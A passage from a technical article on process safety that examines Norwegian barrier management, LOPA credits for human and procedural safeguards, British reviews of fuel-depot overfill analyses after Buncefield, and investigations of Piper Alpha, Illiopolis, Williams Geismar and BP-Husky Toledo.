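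PSA says that neither a procedure nor the risk assessment a crew does before a job is a barrier element in itself. This matches the LOPA textbook and the bow-tie guidance that classes training as a degradation control. PSA also keeps the usual ranking of controls, normally preferring passive barriers to active ones and automatic activation to human intervention. But it adds that people are better than technical systems at handling situations nobody planned for.

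### Requirements for a gas leak

In PSA's example, gas leaks from process equipment on an offshore platform. Gas detection automatically disconnects ignition sources and shuts down production. The control room operator can then start a blowdown, which sends gas from the equipment to the flare, lowering the pressure behind the leak. The technical elements include the control panel, the valves and the flare stack. The operator is the organisational element, and the steps they take to start the blowdown are the operational element.

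Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, give sample requirements that fit this case. They wrote the guidance at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and drew many of its examples from the Goliat floating production vessel. The table arranges some of them under PSA's three kinds of element:

| Element | Requirement | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
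| Gas detector (technical) | Responds within 4 seconds | Function tests |
| Blowdown valve (technical) | PFD below 0.005 | Tests and real activations of all comparable valves |
| Control room operator (organisational) | Holds a valid alarm response course | Regular review of competence records |
| Control room operator (organisational) | Has at least 8 hours' rest a day | Review of time sheets |
| Emergency management team (organisational) | Assembles within 5 minutes | Scheduled exercises |
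| Starting the blowdown (operational) | Operator acts once detectors confirm gas | Exercises, simulations or logs of real events |
| Raising the alarm (operational) | Control room alerts the installation manager within 1 minute | Scheduled exercises |
| Calling for help (operational) | Rescue coordination centre receives the alert within 10 minutes | Scheduled exercises |

These are examples, not legal limits, and a company would have to add to them. Hauge and Øien say a company might specify a response time for manual blowdown but don't suggest one, though they do give the operator 2 minutes to close a pipeline's inlet valve if its overpressure protection fails. A company that chose the same limit for blowdown could write: "A control room operator with a valid alarm response course is on duty at all times and starts the blowdown within 2 minutes of confirmed gas. Each shift demonstrates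 this in exercises." PSA says that requirements should normally suit the most serious incident, so the company would have to show that 2 minutes is fast enough for the leak that leaves the least time to respond.

Requirements that look achievable individually may conflict. Hauge and Øien note that a few roles, especially control room operators, have tasks in many barrier functions. Suppose an operator takes 50 seconds to alert the installation manager and 90 seconds to start the blowdown, and each task meets its limit when practised alone. If the operator must do both in that order, the blowdown starts after 140 seconds, 20 seconds late.

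PSA tells companies to assess staffing against all the tasks in a chain of events, their order and the time available. This assessment should reveal a conflict like this one. Section 5 also requires "sufficient independence" between barriers, and Havtil explains in its guideline that a single fault should not disable several important barriers. Bridges and colleagues give a more definite rule for LOPA, allowing credit for a work group only once in a scenario.

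### Requirements that nobody can check

Hauge and Øien found that companies have many performance requirements for equipment, from regulations, standards and project documents, but often very few for staff and their actions.

One of PSA's own examples shows how a requirement can remain too vague to test. It concerns a kick, which is a flow of fluid from the rock into a well during drilling and can lead to a blowout. A mudlogger, who monitors the drilling fluid, warns the driller of an influx, and the driller decides what to do. PSA lists the kinds of requirement that apply:

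- two independent measuring systems
- specific competence for each position
- drills and joint training
- criteria for recognising a kick and acting on it
- a response time
- clear confirmation of messages

The list contains no values for the criteria or the response time, so a company that copied it into its own documents would have nothing to test. To make it testable, the company could require the mudlogger to call the driller within one minute if the fluid tanks gain more than a stated volume, and the driller to finish checking the well for flow within five minutes. The company would have to work out the right figures for each well.

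PSA is more exact about security guards at a site that intruders might attack. They have to respond to an alarm, verify it and notify the police within two minutes. A timed exercise can check this, but it won't show how guards would cope with an intruder who has studied their routine.

The regulations call for verifiable requirements, but PSA accepts that some requirements for people will be qualitative. It warns that attending a course is not always enough, and that the company must also assess the competence a person has achieved. Yet most of Hauge and Øien's sample requirements for competence are for valid course certificates. Companies can check these automatically from staff records, and Hauge and Øien recommend automatic checks where possible. A company could therefore monitor certificates closely because it is easy, and seldom find out whether the people who hold them can do the job.

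Setting and checking requirements was still a problem in 2025. *Redusere risiko for feilhandlinger ved håndtering av maritime hendelser* (Chedi Choudary, Davidsen et al., 2025), a report for Havtil on reducing errors in maritime incidents, describes weaknesses in how offshore installations define barrier functions, set acceptance criteria and verify performance. It gives inadequate tools and a limited understanding of barrier management as one possible explanation.

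Performance requirements for equipment can be poor too. Havtil's June 2025 audit of a drilling rig, *COSL Drilling COSLInnovator electrical facilities safety instrumented systems and technical safety*, lists inadequate performance standards among eight breaches of the regulations.

### Long lists and disputed elements

PSA blames part of the difficulty of setting performance requirements on a widespread belief that anything which might help prevent an accident is a barrier. A company can set a time limit for starting a blowdown, but a verifiable requirement for "good safety culture" as a barrier against gas leaks is much harder to write.

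PSA's earlier definition of a barrier may have encouraged the belief. Hauge and Øien report the objection that the definition could cover almost anything, including maintenance, training and audits, although they think PSA never intended this. They propose using "barrier" only for planned measures that regain control after something has gone wrong or limit the consequences. Lay and colleagues make a similar distinction between safeguards and controls.

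Hauge and Øien's examples are broader than their definition. Their breakdown of how to prevent leaks from process equipment includes corrosion inspections, work permits and a bolt-tightening procedure. Crews use all of these during normal work, before any loss of control.

The Norwegian guidance also differs on procedures. Hauge and Øien count a written procedure as an operational element only if staff need it "there and then", as with a checklist for starting up subsea wells without overpressure. They class the operator's action as a task, not an element. The oil company Statoil (now Equinor) and guidance for the Norwegian Shipowners' Association count the action as an operational element, but have no separate category for the people who perform it.

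The choice of definition can change what a company has to report. If the start-up checklist disappears from the control room, a company using Hauge and Øien's definition has an impaired barrier element, and section 5 requires it to make staff aware of the impairment and compensate for it. Under PSA's definition, losing the checklist worsens a performance-influencing factor, and the company must judge whether the operator can still do the job. According to Hauge and Øien, PSA allows companies to use other definitions if they otherwise meet the regulations.

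Even specialists mix up barrier elements with the systems that support them. Chedi Choudary and colleagues wrote their report partly to make barrier management easier to understand. In a passage on rig stability, they list procedures, staff competence and checks of stability calculations as organisational barriers, but a few pages later they define organisational elements as structures, roles and responsibilities.

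### Knowing which barriers are impaired today

Hauge and Øien distinguish between meeting a requirement over time and being able to perform now. An operator who started the blowdown within 2 minutes in last month's exercise may be ill tonight. Whether people can perform now depends on facts such as who is absent, whose course has expired and which exercises are overdue.

LOPA handles such facts poorly because a PFD is an average. When an untrained stand-in covers a shift, the barrier is missing, but the PFD doesn't show which shift that is. Under section 5, the company has to know that the barrier is impaired on that shift and respond, for example by calling in a qualified operator or postponing work that could cause a leak.

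Companies don't always manage this. In early 2024 Havtil audited the drilling rig Shelf Drilling Barsk, whose owner was applying for the acknowledgement of compliance (AoC) that lets a mobile rig work in Norway. Havtil's *Shelf Drilling Shelf Drilling Barsk AoC audit maintenance management* lists operational and organisational barriers among many breaches. The company promised to finish its barrier management system by 30 April 2025.

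At a follow-up audit late that year, Havtil found that the system was still unfinished; the company now expected to complete it in early 2026. The company did not know which of its operational and organisational barriers were out of action or impaired, and it had not carried out the monthly review its own procedure required. It said a heavy workload and too little capacity might be the reason. Havtil's *Shelf Drilling Shelf Drilling Barsk management of barriers and maintenance* calls the uncorrected faults serious breaches and orders the company to correct them.

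The missing information mattered because the rig had known weaknesses in its human barriers. Havtil's August 2025 audit, *Shelf Drilling Shelf Drilling Barsk emergency preparedness and logistics*, had found breaches concerning the competence of emergency teams and the systematic training of the emergency organisation.

One troubled rig doesn't show how common such failures are. Havtil's *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents* refers more generally to weaknesses in the industry's barrier management, but gives no figures.

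### Compared with a credit of zero or ten

The Norwegian approach has the clearest advantage where LOPA gives no credit for human action. If a company's analysts leave the operator's blowdown out of the calculation, the company has no reason under LOPA to set a time limit for it or to practise it. Section 5 still requires the company to set requirements for the operator and the action if the barrier depends on them.

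The advantage is smaller where the operator's response earns a credit of ten. Bridges and colleagues already expect companies to validate that response, although most of the companies they deal with have no programme for doing so. In Norway, a regulator can cite a company for a breach if the company doesn't know whether such a barrier works.

Norwegian requirements for human and organisational barriers usually lack a success rate. In Hauge and Øien's examples, the valve has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), while the people have time limits and courses. Suppose two platforms both require blowdown within 2 minutes, but operators miss the limit once in 50 leaks on the first platform and once in 5 on the second. If each platform has a serious leak once in ten years, a leak without a timely blowdown happens 0.002 times a year on the first and 0.02 times a year on the second, a tenfold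 difference under the same requirement. If the second platform holds four exercises a year and its operators miss the limit as often in exercises as in leaks, it has about a 41 percent chance of passing them all.

Without a success rate, a company also can't calculate whether its barriers are sufficient or whether it needs another automatic trip. But PSA says that quantitative analysis alone is usually not enough to decide whether a barrier is needed, and that some sensible measures, such as keeping hot surfaces away from possible diesel leaks, have effects nobody can quantify.

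A company could combine the two approaches by requiring operators to start the blowdown within 2 minutes in at least 95 percent of exercises. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would need 59 exercises without a failure. It would still need the checks on staffing and training, because even after years of good results, the control room could be without a qualified operator on a given night.

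Another option is to design the system to withstand a mistake. Standards Norway's *Annex K* (2026), a presentation on barrier management for a Norwegian offshore standard, applies this idea to marine systems, which keep a floating rig stable and in position. Designers have to guard against any single failure, whether technical or by an operator. They can do this without a human error probability, but the protection may not be enough if a tired crew makes two mistakes.

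## Checking an analysis for credit it has not earned

A PFD of 0.1 looks the same in a LOPA whether it came from 59 successful drills or from a list in a textbook. A reviewer has to trace each figure to its evidence and check whether the safeguards share parts or people. British regulators did many such reviews after a petrol tank overflowed in 2005, when they collected LOPAs of the same kind of accident from fuel depots across the country.

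### The Buncefield overfill

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* describes how a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, in December 2005. On the night of 10 December, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. Supervisors relied on the gauge's three alarms to know when to act, but all three used its reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut the valves automatically, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

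An analyst could have listed five safeguards for this tank: the gauge, its three alarms and the switch. Under LOPA's rules they count as at most two layers, because the gauge and its alarms all failed when the gauge stuck.

The usual failure frequency for such a gauge would also have been far too low. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. If each counts as a failure, the rate was around 50 a year, 500 times the typical 0.1. A reviewer who asked for the site's records might have missed this, since supervisors often freed the gauge themselves and didn't always log the fault. The switch had a record of periodic tests, but the tests left it unable to work.

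### Fifteen analyses from fuel sites

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPAs that fuel storage companies had sent to HSE. The reviewers, who worked at HSE's laboratory, discussed seven in detail and published the main figures for all 15. They took the companies' descriptions at face value and had no other knowledge of the sites, so they warn that some of their comments may be wrong.

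The most common problem was that analysts took values from tables in IEC 61511, the standard for automatic trips, without showing that the values suited their site. Some then multiplied several of these values together. The reviewers call one such company Company D. It estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much petrol and overfill a particular tank:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Ship deliveries a year | 4 |
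| Ship carries more petrol than its documents state | 0.01 |
| Outside inspector misses the excess | 0.001 |
| Operator monitoring the transfer misses it | 0.75 |
| Operator at the tank misses it on the level gauge | 0.001 |
| The overflow happens at this tank and not another | 1/9 |

The product is about 0.0000000033 a year, or once in 300 million years, before the analysis counts any protection layers. Records from four deliveries a year could not support a frequency that low.

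The operators' two checks also appear to rely on the same gauge. If the gauge is wrong one time in a hundred, both operators will miss the excess at least that often, but the table lists the chance as 0.00075. The factor of 1/9 is wrong for a different reason. It would be valid only if the company had also divided its risk target among the tanks, which it had not.

Protection layers shared parts and people too. At Company B, the tank gauge and the supposedly independent high-level switch sent their alarms through the same programmable controller. At Company E, the same operator seemed to answer both alarms. Eleven of the 15 studies relied on two alarms, each with an operator's response. Five of those gave each alarm layer a PFD of 0.19, combining 0.1 for the equipment with 0.1 for the operator, then multiplied the two layers' PFDs to get 0.036. If one shift answers both alarms, only one layer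 can be counted, because the rule credits a work group only once. The combined PFD is then 0.19 instead of 0.036, which makes the estimated accident frequency about five times as high.

Chambers and colleagues also found overlapping factors. Company A entered 0.1 for the chance that someone would be in the affected area and another 0.1 for the chance that the accident would kill them. It justified the second figure by saying that few people were on the site, but the first figure already covers the chance that nobody is there. The second should be the chance of death if someone is there, so 0.1 could be up to ten times too low.

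Company B put the chance of failing to detect an overflow at 0.019, partly by taking credit for two vapour and liquid detectors that it didn't have but might install near the tank. Without them, detection depended on an operator who walked past every two hours, and the reviewers would accept no probability below 0.75.

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result with different values for uncertain inputs, which can show how much such figures matter. Only one of the studies included this kind of analysis, and it varied a single input.

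These faults didn't always change what companies planned to build. The reports on 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better automatic system, and Chambers and colleagues thought this sensible given the poor data. In other cases the numbers mattered to the decision. Company F, for example, calculated that it needed no further protection, but the reviewers believed that correcting its errors could show a need for at least the lowest grade of trip. The company later decided to install a middle-grade one.

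### Company G's credit for training

Company G stored a flammable liquid similar to petrol in two tanks, which it filled by pipeline from its main plant. Its analysis multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and familiarisation, and by 0.5 for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues suggested removing both factors but did not publish a recalculated result. The inputs are in the review, so anyone can do the sum:

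| Factor | Company G's analysis | Without the two credits |
|---|---|---|
| All initiating events, per year | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of ignition | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Staff training | 0.2 | None |
| Fire alarm and emergency procedures | 0.5 | None |
| Three protection layers combined | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |
| Accident frequency, per year | 0.0019 | 0.019 |

The two credits lowered the calculated frequency from about once in 52 years to once in 520 years. An analyst would allow the same tenfold reduction for a working trip of the lowest grade.

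Company G's credits for training and emergency procedures are easy to miss in the review's appendix. They are in row 8, although the main text numbers the study 7. The 0.2 for training is listed under "probability of fatality" and the 0.5 for emergency procedures under "detection of overflow". A reviewer who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect a credit for training.

Removing the credits makes the appendix's target of 0.000001 a year much harder to reach. With the credits, a new trip would need a PFD of about 0.0005, which is within the range of the high grade. Without them, it would need a PFD of about 0.00005, half the lowest value that grade covers.

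The corrected figure of 0.019 isn't the true accident frequency either, because other inputs were doubtful. Company G assumed that its tank gauging system would fail dangerously once every two years, which the reviewers thought too cautious. Changing that to once every ten years lowers the corrected result to 0.011, still almost six times the company's figure.

The three protection layers were a manual shutdown from the control room, an operator's response to the gauging system's alarms, and an automatic valve trip. The reviewers judged that these shared too many components to be effective. If the gauging system fails, no alarm sounds and the operator has no reason to press the shutdown button, so only the valve trip is left, with a PFD of 0.42. At the company's own failure rate of 0.5 a year, gauge failures alone would then cause 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.084 fires a year, or one every 12 years.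 A site would notice tank fires that frequent without a LOPA, so the failure rate is probably too high. A reviewer who corrects only the errors that make an analysis look too safe can end up overestimating the risk.

### After the new guidance

The British guidance for fuel sites took the 2009 findings into account. Regulators then asked the 50 British sites with relevant tanks for LOPAs that followed the guidance, and Chambers and Pearson described the initial results in 2011. They found better supporting evidence in some of the new studies. In 2006, most of the evidence had been engineers' statements that cited a single source.

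Many of the old faults were still there. One engineer didn't know where the company's error probabilities came from, but said it had always used them. Some analysts used the manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level sensor as the failure rate of the whole gauging system, leaving out the other components and the people who set the system up. Others described an "independent alarm layer" consisting of a sensor and an alarm, without saying who would respond or how they would stop the flow. Even where the alarms were separate, both responses could depend on closing the same valve.

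Sites also claimed credit for informal cross-checks, and one such claim produced the one-in-a-million figure for two operators. The sites had to list everyone who took part in their LOPAs. None listed a human factors specialist, although every study involved human error.

Comparing sources may not expose a bad value. Chambers and Pearson point out that publications often repeat one another's data, so two handbooks may give the same figure only because one copied the other. They prefer a site's own performance records if there are enough to be statistically meaningful. If the evidence is uncertain or missing, the analyst should use a cautious value.

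Chambers and Pearson don't count how many studies had each fault, so their paper can't show whether the guidance made over-crediting less common. Neither British review used a random sample of LOPAs from other industries.

### Values that nobody validates

Two of LOPA's originators have seen similar problems in their consulting work around the world. In their 2026 paper, Bridges and colleagues complain that sites don't check the values they pick from lists and don't maintain their safeguards well enough to achieve those values. Following industry advice on maintenance isn't enough if the site's own tests show that a particular relief valve is damaged every time someone removes it for inspection.

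Lay and colleagues give an example of what can happen without such checks. An employer relied on an emergency cooling system for a reactor, but when the main cooling failed, staff found the emergency system disconnected. Minutes later the reactor exploded and killed four workers.

Sites that do use their own records can still get the failure rate wrong. According to Bridges and colleagues, staff may leave out failures found and corrected before they caused trouble, or may have too few years of data to support a low rate. Bridges and colleagues would expect a site to report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but they put the industry's actual ratio at about 2. Unreported near misses, like the unlogged faults at Buncefield, make safeguards look more reliable than they are.

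When the calculated frequency is above the target, some analysts also add enabling conditions or conditional modifiers that may not apply to the scenario. The originators call this cooking the numbers. Another trick is to count one automatic trip, with two sensors and two valves but a single controller, as two independent trips, although a controller fault would disable both.

The originators and the British reviewers, Chambers and colleagues, disagree about how common such errors are. The originators say analysts don't often break the independence rule, at least not intentionally, but the reviewers found that many of the 15 studies they examined failed to show independence. The two groups looked at different companies, so both may be right about the analyses they saw.

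A larger disagreement is about whether companies' errors overstate or understate risk. In the originators' experience, companies tend to overestimate risk and buy safety systems they don't need. For example, some analysts assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's set point. Manufacturers test vessels at 130 to 150 percent of that pressure, and the originators wouldn't expect a catastrophic rupture below 300 percent. The originators are consultants, and they base their claim about overestimation on experience with their own clients, not on a survey.

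It is compatible with the British findings, because a LOPA can overstate the consequence of an accident and also give too much credit to the safeguards against it. The two errors won't reliably cancel out. A company might buy a trip for a vessel that was never likely to burst, while leaving a petrol tank protected only by two alarms and one operator.

The originators themselves think calculated frequencies can be much too low. Nuclear plants were predicted to have one core meltdown per million reactor-years, but the originators count five published meltdowns in an estimated 9,000 reactor-years, about 600 times the predicted rate. The count is rough, but it is one reason they regard any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year as meaningless. By that standard, no LOPA could show that the overfilled tank in the worked example meets its target of 0.00001 a year.

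### How far expert teams differ

A company that doubts a LOPA might ask a second team to repeat it. A European project tested how closely experts agree in full quantitative risk analyses, which are more detailed than LOPA. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant, a real site whose identity the project concealed. All the teams had the same documents, could visit the site, and received the answers to questions the other teams asked.

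Six of the teams estimated frequencies for the same 11 accidents. They came closest on the breakage of a 4-inch pipe, for which the highest estimate was 12 times the lowest. They were furthest apart on an ammonia truck breaking away from its unloading arm, which one team expected about once in 270 years and another once in nearly 7 million years. Both assumed ten deliveries a year, but the team with the higher frequency included other causes, such as the arm moving too far, and these made up most of its estimate. The median ratio between the highest and lowest estimates for an accident was about 150. Lay and colleagues report that the project's estimates of frequencies and consequences typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

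A factor of 100 equals the full credit for a middle-grade trip. The teams disagreed this much even though they did not have to judge procedures in any depth, because the project left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. For pipes, Lauridsen and colleagues traced the differences to choices such as which failure database to use, how much of a pipe to include, and whether to count only the hours when the pipe was in use.

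The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, so a second analysis is better for testing a ranking than for confirming a number. Bridges and colleagues similarly advise companies to trust LOPA's comparisons between options more than its absolute results. A reviewer can make the same kind of comparison for a doubtful credit by calculating the result with and without it, then asking what at the site accounts for the difference.

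### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| A factor for training, procedures or safety culture | Who does what during the accident, and does the analysis already count that person? |
| An event expected once in millions of years | Could one mistake or faulty instrument defeat several of the checks? |
| A round value with only a standard or handbook as its source | What do the site's own tests and records show? |
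| Two layers with the same operator, sensor, controller or valve | What is the result with only one of them? |
| The same argument, such as low staffing, behind two factors | Does the second factor assume that the first has already happened? |
| A layer that ends with an alarm | Who responds, how do they stop the flow, and have they practised it? |
| Credit for planned equipment | What is the result until it is working? |
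| Records with no failures | Would staff log a fault that they fixed themselves? |
| A result that only just meets the target | Which doubtful value would make it fail, and did anyone add a factor after seeing the first result? |

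## Testing the credit against major accidents

Reviewers can find credit that nobody has justified, but a calculation doesn't show how a safeguard performs when it is needed. Accident investigations give some evidence of that performance. The four accidents below happened at sites that relied on a permit system, a rule about bypassing an interlock, a sealed valve and an operator's response to alarms.

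### Piper Alpha, 1988

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the North Sea oil and gas platform Piper Alpha started fires that destroyed it. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two rescuers also died.

That day, a maintenance crew had taken out of service one of the platform's two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, and removed the pump's relief valve. The crew couldn't finish before the shift changed, so they covered the opening with a metal plate.

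The platform's permit-to-work system should have prevented anyone from starting the pump in this state. Such a system requires a crew to have a signed permit before beginning a job, and nobody may return the equipment to service until the permit shows that the job is complete. But the pump and its relief valve had separate permits. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), neither permit mentioned the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

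The incoming shift could have learned of the problem at the handover. According to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), the outgoing shift discussed the pump but not the relief valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log contained any mention of the valve. When the other pump failed that night, the crew started the first one. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded on the balance of probabilities that condensate leaked from the covered opening and ignited.

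There were warnings before the accident. IChemE says that permits often lacked signatures and gas test results, and that operations staff often closed or suspended them without inspecting the job. Some workers also knew that handovers and log entries were a continuing problem.

Nobody had given the permit system a PFD, because LOPA did not yet exist. The permit, the handover and the logs all depended on the same people recording or passing on the same fact, so one omission could defeat all three. An analyst today might mistakenly credit them as three separate checks.

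Cullen made 106 recommendations, according to The Press and Journal. One was that permit systems should require crews to lock and tag isolation valves. Crews are less likely to overlook a lock than a form in a file, but someone still has to fit the lock.

### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, 2004

The plant at Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, in rows of similar reactors. An interlock held each reactor's bottom valve shut when the pressure inside was above 10 psi. CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) describes how an operator bypassed it.

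The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added a way to bypass the interlock. If a reaction got out of control, operators could connect the reactor to an empty one and avoid a release that the company would have to report. To do this they had to open the bottom valve at high pressure, so Borden provided an air hose that could open it directly. A supervisor had to authorise the hose's use but did not have to be present. Anyone could reach the hose, and using it left no trace.

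On 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning an empty reactor. The CSB believes he went downstairs to drain it, walked to the wrong reactor and found its valve wouldn't open. He probably thought the valve was faulty, so he connected the air hose. The reactor was full and at about 70 psi. Vinyl chloride poured into the building and exploded within about five minutes, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

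The operator had not asked for permission. He had no radio or intercom, and would have had to climb the stairs to check the reactor's status. But asking might not have helped, because a supervisor who didn't come to look could have approved the bypass for the reactor the operator thought he was standing under.

In 1992 a hazard review recommended having a supervisor witness every bypass and replacing the hose with a system that required a supervisor's key. Borden adopted neither recommendation. In 1999 another review noted that opening the wrong valve could cause a fire and injuries, and that a similar mistake had already happened, but it accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient safeguards.

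Two more warnings came after Formosa bought the plant in 2002. In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant opened the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which dispersed without igniting. In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis used the air hose without permission and transferred the contents of the wrong reactor. Managers retrained the operators and set a 1 April deadline for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on a design, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

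The CSB thinks a LOPA would probably have given no credit to either the authorisation rule or the interlock, because the interlock was easy to bypass. It recommended that Formosa use LOPA for high-risk hazards and install suitable safeguards. It also concluded that a strict bypass policy, together with physical control over the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

Physical controls also have to be well designed. By 2005, Formosa's Delaware City plant had put two locks on each bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. Under plant policy, the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room. In May 2005, a cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and opened it.

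### Williams Geismar, 2013

At the Williams company's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, two heat exchangers called reboilers used hot water to boil liquid propane for a distillation column. A relief valve on top of the column originally protected all three vessels. Williams later fitted valves that could isolate one reboiler for cleaning while the other ran. When those valves were closed, the idle reboiler had no pressure relief.

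The administrative control meant to prevent this was a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position so that nobody moves it without authority. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces how the company came to believe it had seals on both reboilers:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Williams installs the valves and restarts the plant before completing the safety review of the change. The reviewers decide that the valves don't need car seals. |
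| 2006 | A hazard review finds that the reboilers may lack pressure relief and recommends locking open at least one valve on each. |
| 2008 | An outside engineer warns Williams of the same hazard. Williams decides that its plan to fit car seals will deal with it. |
| 2010 | Williams marks the 2006 recommendation complete, but only the reboiler in use has a seal. |
| 2011 | The next hazard review lists seals on both reboilers as safeguards and rates overpressure "improbable". Nobody checks the equipment. |
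| 2012 | An employee notes by email that only the reboiler in use needs a seal. Managers mark the 2011 review's recommendation complete. |

On 13 June 2013, a supervisor was looking for the cause of a drop in hot water flow. The CSB concluded that he probably opened the water valves on an idle reboiler. Propane had collected in the reboiler during its 16 months out of use, and no instrument showed it was there. About three minutes later the reboiler burst. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

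CSB cites generic PFDs of 0.1 for a car seal and 0.01 for a relief valve. But the idle reboiler had no seal, so the PFD of that safeguard was 1. The accident is therefore not evidence of how often a fitted seal fails. It shows that an analyst also has to ask how likely the safeguard is to exist.

The engineered alternative to car seals was a relief valve on each reboiler, which Williams installed after the accident. CSB argues that a 2006 recommendation to install these valves would have been harder to carry out incorrectly, because a relief valve is fixed equipment. The person leading the 2006 review mistakenly believed that both reboilers normally ran at once, which probably contributed to the choice of car seals.

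The industry standard at the time let companies choose between a relief device and administrative controls, with a vague warning about relying on administrative controls. The 2014 edition requires a relief device if closing a valve could raise the pressure above the design code's limit. The CSB wanted the American Petroleum Institute to remove a passage that still seemed to accept procedures and signs for heat exchangers.

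### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

The weak safeguard in Toledo was the operator's response to an alarm, which often earns a credit of ten. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a day of process upsets on 20 September 2022, after a leak that morning shut down part of the refinery.

In the evening, a drum began to overfill with naphtha, a flammable liquid. A control room operator opened a valve to send some of it to a tower that was handling only vapour at the time. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a second drum, which normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces. When the second drum's high-level alarm sounded, the operator asked colleagues outside to check the drum, and they began to drain it.

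More than 18,700 barrels a day were flowing towards the fuel gas drum, but its closed drain could remove only about 9,800. Two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited and killed them both. A general procedure told operators never to drain material to the ground, but the refinery had no instructions for dealing with a high level in this drum.

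The refinery's hazard reviews had listed three safeguards against the tower overflowing into the drum: alarms with operator response, relief valves on the tower, and automatic furnace trips. The relief valves could stop the tower from bursting but not from overflowing. The trips could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes. Only the operators' response to the alarms could stop the overflow.

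The operators received 3,712 alarms in about twelve hours, or one every 12 seconds, and had to pick out the important ones. A PFD of 0.1 for responding to a clear alarm does not apply in those conditions. Every worker also had the right to stop unsafe work, and some had used it before. But one operator told investigators that the evening's trouble had seemed like a "normal upset", and nobody stopped the process in time.

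Reviewers may have removed an engineered safeguard because a LOPA credited the wrong equipment. Early plans for the unit included an interlock to close the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high. According to a project note, the scenario needed only a relief valve under a generic LOPA. The reviewers had not considered an overflow into the fuel gas drum, and CSB thinks they may have removed the interlock for that reason.

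In 2019 naphtha had overflowed into the same drum, but operators closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. The refinery added no engineered safeguard afterward. CSB recommended preventing overfilling with engineered controls that do not rely solely on people. The refinery's new owner has since added such safeguards to the units involved. CSB rates this response as acceptable but has kept the recommendation open because it is meant to cover all the refinery's vessels.

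### Why these failures don't give a PFD

Investigators study these sites because something went wrong, so their reports can show how procedures fail but not how often. At Toledo, operators stopped one overflow in 2019 and failed to stop another in 2022, a record compatible with almost any PFD.

At Illiopolis, the rule about bypassing the interlock failed in both of the known incidents in 2004. But if an operator at the wrong reactor found the valve held shut, realised the mistake and walked away, there would probably be no record. The rule's PFD is 1 if that never happened, but 0.1 if it happened 18 times, because the rule then failed in 2 cases out of 20.

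Accident reports can also hide a difference in reliability between two types of safeguard. Suppose many plants have a procedure with a PFD of 0.1, backed up by an automatic trip with a PFD of 0.01. An accident happens only if both fail. Every accident report would therefore list one failed procedure and one failed trip, even though the procedure fails ten times as often.

Comparing accidents at plants with only one safeguard avoids this problem, but the analyst still needs to know how often each safeguard was needed. Suppose plants need such procedures 1,000 times and relief valves 10,000 times. If the procedures have a PFD of 0.1 and the valves have a PFD of 0.01, each would fail 100 times.

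Formosa's incidents come closer to giving a useful rate. Between buying Illiopolis in April 2002 and CSB's report in March 2007, Formosa operated that plant for two years and three other PVC plants for about five years each, or roughly 17 plant-years. Operators emptied or transferred the wrong reactor at least four times, about once every four years per plant. Nobody knows how many times operators cleaned a reactor without making this mistake, so the rate gives no PFD for any single rule. But it shows that the safeguards as a whole were too weak. Even if only one such mistake in a hundred killed someone, the frequency of fatal accidents would be about 0.002 a year per plant, about 200 times the target for one death in the tank example.

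The same selection applies to warnings. Each site had warnings that look obvious in hindsight, but other plants may have overdue recommendations and carelessly handled permits without having a major accident. A warning can justify fixing a safeguard even if it doesn't reliably predict disaster.

### Counts across many accidents

Studies of larger numbers of accidents have tried to measure how much each type of failure contributes. In an appendix to the Illiopolis report, CSB reproduces several from the 1970s and 1980s, and their results vary widely:

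- Joschek (1981) attributed 80 to 90 percent of accidents in the chemical industry to human error.
- Rasmussen (1989) studied 190 accidents and listed insufficient knowledge in 34 percent, design errors in 32 percent, procedure errors in 24 percent and personnel errors in 16 percent.
- Butikofer (1986) attributed 41 percent of accidents in petrochemical and refinery units to equipment and design failures, another 41 percent to personnel and maintenance failures, and 11 percent to inadequate procedures.

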